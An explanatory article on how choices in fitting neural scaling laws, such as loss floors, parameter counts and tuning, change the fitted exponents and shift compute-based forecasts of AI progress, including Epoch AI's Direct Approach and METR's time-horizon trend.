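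Training problems distort this slope too. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the long warmup and the large batches each raised the loss at small budgets by as much as 0.5 nats, which steepens the line. The missing last layer makes it shallower, and the two effects almost canceled, but they don't always. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with an added library of concepts that is the same size at every scale. The library raises the losses of the smallest models most, so the fitted exponents are probably steeper than the rate that larger models would follow.

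Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a loss floor to their tuned runs and got an exponent of about 0.1, twice Kaplan and colleagues' corrected value of 0.050. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.94 nats matched the predicted trend.

Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting the floor can understate loss exponents by more than a factor of two. They fitted loss against parameters for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Adding a floor nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They also refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with a small neural network in place of the usual loss formula. This gave a compute exponent of 0.16, so the Chinchilla value does not depend heavily on that formula.

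The floor also explains most of the spread in compute exponents across the wider literature. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, collected published exponents and found that nearly all the fits without a floor give about 0.05. The exponent is 0.048 for both GPT-3 and DeepSeek's models, and about 0.05 for a pure power law fitted to the Chinchilla data. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they read the points off a published plot and got 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one.

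Their own runs, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, show how much these choices can change the exponent fitted to a single dataset. Depending on how high they let the floor go, the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074. With the floor left free, it was 0.065 for non-embedding compute and 0.074 for compute that includes the embeddings. With no floor and non-embedding compute, it was 0.043. Even their highest value is less than half of Chinchilla's, partly because their fitted floor was only about 1.05 nats. Two exponents can therefore differ by a factor of two even when both fits include a floor.

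### What to check before comparing two exponents

Published error bars do not cover these choices. On RefinedWeb, Porian and colleagues' 95% interval for a went from 0.82–0.85 in the first setup to 0.49–0.50 in the last. Readers have to check the methods instead, but papers often omit them. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 36 define the variables in their equations and 19 provide analysis code. Li and colleagues also refitted scaling laws to three collections of runs, changing one choice at a time, and their results are relevant to most of the questions below.

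1. What do N and C include? Fifteen of the 51 papers don't explain how they counted parameters or FLOP. When Li and colleagues refitted Porian and colleagues' runs, leaving embeddings out of N changed the law substantially, while leaving them out of C made little difference. For models below about a billion parameters, it is worth recounting before comparing. An embedding table has as many parameters as the vocabulary size times the model's width.

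2. Did the fit include a floor, and at what value? If only one of the two did, γ·(L − E)/L converts its exponent into a slope of total loss, which the reader can compare with the other at a similar loss. The exact floor matters less when losses are high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes a floor of 1.9 nats and reports that other reasonable values barely change its exponents. For a given slope at 5 nats, raising the floor from 1.6 to 2.2 increases the implied γ by about a fifth. At 2.5 nats, it triples it.

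3. Did the researchers tune each model size? Pearce and Song's tiny models gave a = 0.58 with one learning rate for all sizes and 0.49 with the best rate for each. Li and colleagues also got very different laws from different fixed learning rates. One of those fixed rates produced the lowest fitting error of all, so a close fit is no evidence of good tuning.

4. What range of sizes and token ratios did the runs cover? Li and colleagues fitted one law to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and another to runs with at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOP, the first put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22, so each fit largely returned the range it started with. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

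5. Which data and tokenizer did they use? DeepSeek reported an allocation exponent of 0.524 on its main dataset and 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and credited the higher value to cleaner text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. The tokenizer matters for loss exponents because it determines how much text a token covers, and so the loss per token. A floor fitted with one tokenizer does not carry over to another.

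## How a small change in the exponent alters a forecast

A compute-based forecast turns a scaling exponent into a date in four steps:

1. Choose a target loss.
2. Use a scaling law to convert that loss into an amount of training compute.
3. Use the growth rate of training compute to convert that amount into a date.
4. Argue that a model with that loss would have the ability in question.

Step 2 uses the exponent. For step 3, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

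### Large errors in compute, smaller errors in dates

Under a pure power law, halving the loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, that is 2^20, or about 1,050,000 times. With their uncorrected 0.057, it is about 190,000 times. A difference of 0.007 in the exponent therefore changes the compute requirement by a factor of 5.5.

The date moves much less. If compute grows 5 times a year, the two increases take 8.6 and 7.6 years. For a cut in loss by a factor r and compute that grows g times a year,

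years = ln r / (γ · ln g).

The waiting time is inversely proportional to the exponent γ, so a small error in γ changes the wait by about the same percentage. Raising γ by 14%, from 0.050 to 0.057, shortens the wait by 12%.

The allocation exponents affect forecasts of how much text developers will need. If compute grows 1,000-fold, the optimal number of training tokens grows 6.5-fold at b = 0.27 and 32-fold at b = 0.50. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would become about 9 trillion or 44 trillion. If compute keeps growing at its current rate, the amount of data needed rises tenfold in 5.3 years under the lower exponent and in 2.9 years under the higher one.

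The proportional rule for dates holds only while compute grows steadily. If compute grows 5 times a year for five years and then only 1.5 times a year, halving the loss takes 19.3 years with an exponent of 0.050 and 15.1 years with 0.057. The gap widens from about one year to more than four. If compute stopped growing at 500,000 times its starting level, developers would reach the target only if the exponent were 0.057.

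Growth may slow for two reasons. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, although they could compensate by using more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

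### The floor can matter more than the exponent

When the formula includes an irreducible loss, the compute needed rises steeply as the target loss approaches that floor. Two parametric fits to the Chinchilla runs illustrate this effect. They differ mainly because one optimizer stopped too early. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit predicts a loss of 1.92 for a model that divides compute optimally between parameters and training data, and Besiroglu and colleagues' fit predicts 1.97. The table gives the extra compute needed to reach lower losses, and the time this takes if compute grows fivefold each year.

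| Target loss | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1.7 times (0.3 years) | 37 times (2.2 years) |
| 1.85 | 10 times (1.5 years) | 6,600 times (5.5 years) |
| 1.80 | 124 times (3.0 years) | unreachable |

The corrected fit has the higher compute exponent, 0.178 against 0.155, but still requires far more compute because its loss floor is higher, at 1.82. Under that fit, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes 6,600 times Gopher's compute budget. If the loss at Gopher's budget is held fixed, substituting only the lower exponent raises the requirement to about 25,000 times, while substituting only the lower floor cuts it to about 27 times.

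Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for their floor. With the exponent and the starting loss held fixed, lowering the floor by that amount puts the requirement for a loss of 1.85 at about 460 times, and raising it by that amount puts the requirement at about 2 billion times. A real refit would adjust the exponents along with the floor, so these figures are not error bars, but they suggest that a forecast for a loss this close to the floor is very unreliable.

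### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) introduced the Direct Approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* as a way to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The approach derives its target from how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a human's.

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and knows exactly how likely both a human and the model would be to write each token. If a human wrote the text, each token gives the judge L − E nats of evidence on average, provided that L is the model's loss on such text and E really is the text's entropy. To become 90% confident, the judge needs about 1.76 nats on average. Human judges are less efficient, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the required length by a slowdown factor, s. The number of tokens a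 human must read is then

k ≈ 1.76 · s / (L − E).

The exponents affect the forecast through L − E, which falls as C^(−γ) when developers split compute optimally. The length k therefore grows as C^γ. This relationship is linear only on logarithmic axes, though Barnett and Besiroglu call it linear.

Epoch AI later built a forecasting model on this formula. Its median for s is 53, and its 80% interval for the required k is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, chosen with the length of a scientific paper in mind. The midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a human judge would need about 415 tokens to tell human writing from that of a model trained with as much compute as Gopher. Raising that to 21,000 tokens would take about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, a hundred billion times Gopher's training compute. Under the corrected fit, it would take about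 3 × 10^32 FLOP, 200 times less.

The correction makes a fixed loss harder to reach but human-like text easier, because the Direct Approach depends on the distance between the loss and its floor. In the corrected fit, that distance starts smaller and shrinks faster.

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, ran Epoch AI's code with both sets of constants. The corrected fit lowered the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median arrival of transformative AI from 2054 to 2044. Those dates come from an early notebook whose other assumptions differ from the later model's, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date.

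Epoch AI's later model allows for some uncertainty in the exponents by drawing α and β from normal distributions centered on 0.34 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Making k ten times longer takes about 60 million times more compute if both exponents are one standard deviation low, and about 390,000 times more if both are one standard deviation high. The model then adds projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Its median date is 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI cautions that these are not its overall views.

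Other inputs matter at least as much as the exponents. When Convergence Analysis required texts ten times longer, the median forecast in the version it used moved from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists two of the method's key assumptions. The first is that producing work indistinguishable from an expert's is enough to show that a model has the expert's ability. This is fairly safe, since Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound and accept that a model could be competent without writing like a human. The second is that performance will keep improving as current scaling laws predict, which is much less safe over eleven orders of magnitude.

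The method also assumes that the fitted floor is the true entropy of the text, but it may instead be the lowest loss that a particular kind of model can reach. If the floor were 0.01 nats above the true entropy, each token of human text would give an ideal judge at least 0.01 nats of evidence on average, however much compute went into training the model. A human judge with the median slowdown would then tell human text from the model's after about 9,300 tokens, and the model could never reach the 21,000-token target. An error of 0.01 nats is a third of the standard error on the corrected floor.

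### Do small exponents mean poor returns?

Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. Ord adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse, because their curve of loss against compute flattens out where a power law would stay straight.

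Ord's arithmetic is right, but the choice of measure makes the returns look worse. In Ord's example, the loss falls from 6 nats to 3, which counts as doubling the accuracy. The probability that the model gives the right token, averaged geometrically, rises from 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20. Ord's measure also includes the loss floor, which explains why the Chinchilla curve flattens. For reducible loss, the corrected fit gives a power of 5.6 instead of 20, so halving it still takes about 49 times the compute.

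Efficiency gains provide part of the millionfold increase in effective compute needed to halve the loss. Ord cites estimates that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, for a combined growth factor of 12. At that rate, the millionfold increase takes 5.6 years instead of 10. Ord objects that such gains only lower the constant in front of the power law and leave the exponent unchanged. For a forecast, though, a constant that falls by the same factor every year has the same effect as faster growth in compute, for as long as the decline continues.

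The more important reply is that a model's loss is not the same as its ability. Ord largely accepts this, and allows that real-world effects and financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. Ability can also improve for reasons that a pretraining exponent does not capture. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

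Some forecasters therefore leave out loss. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long human experts take to complete each of its tasks. It then fits a curve for each AI agent that relates task length to the chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons now double about every 3.6 months. This trend relates task length to calendar time and uses no loss exponent.

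The slope of this trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but with a 3.6-month doubling time this would move a forecast by only about four months. However, a calendar trend combines the effects of compute, algorithms and training methods, so it gives no estimate of how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. A scaling law would be most useful in that case.

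### Can the exponent be treated as fixed?

Most forecasts extend one exponent over many orders of magnitude. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that this is reasonable for routine improvements to one architecture but risky across bigger changes. The paper compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. With a loss floor of 1.9 nats, the compute exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent much more than several years of refinements to the transformer did.

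When two exponents differ, the efficiency gain grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360 times from all the innovations considered. This number is very uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value.

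Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' allocation to Chinchilla's also brings gains that grow with scale, although the model stays the same. Under the older rule, tokens grow only as C^0.27. With Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded β of 0.28, the data term then shrinks as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^−0.076, about half as fast as reducible loss falls under the best split. The data term eventually dominates, and the penalty for the older split keeps growing. The study's estimate of the gain from switching is 3.7 times for the 2023 budget. Its formula gives about 14 times at Gopher's budget and 46 times at 10^25 FLOP.

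Those figures use the uncorrected Chinchilla constants. The corrected ones give about 2.4, 6.6 and 17 times, so the gain still grows with scale but is much smaller. Both sets assume developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

These results are evidence against Ord's claim that algorithmic progress only lowers the constant. They also complicate forecasts like Epoch AI's, which multiply growth in compute by a separate rate of algorithmic progress. If some algorithms bring gains only at larger scales, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this dependence as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if training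 compute could not grow, but takes METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight as evidence against this.

The training text can change the exponent too. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the data exponent β from two measurable properties of a text collection:

- The statistical correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−κ).
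- The next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more context. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount that shrinks as n^(−η).

A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D when there are D training tokens. Setting n^(−κ) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest useful context, which grows as D^(1/(2κ)). Putting that length into the second relation gives

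L − E ∝ D^(−β), with β = η/(2κ).

Cagnetta and colleagues write the formula as γ/(2β), where γ and β are properties of the text, not loss exponents. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, so most of the remaining loss comes from the limit on useful context.

They measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

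| Text | η | κ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text and fitted exponents to the resulting losses. On WikiText, the fitted exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty. The same was true on TinyStories except for the largest datasets, where the models' limited context length probably interfered. The formula has no adjustable constants, so this agreement is more impressive than a good fit from a formula that had them.

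If the predictions are right, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText. A developer who changes the mix of training data may therefore change the exponent. The experiments only tested useful contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and process more than 100,000 at a time. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same formula holds at that scale.
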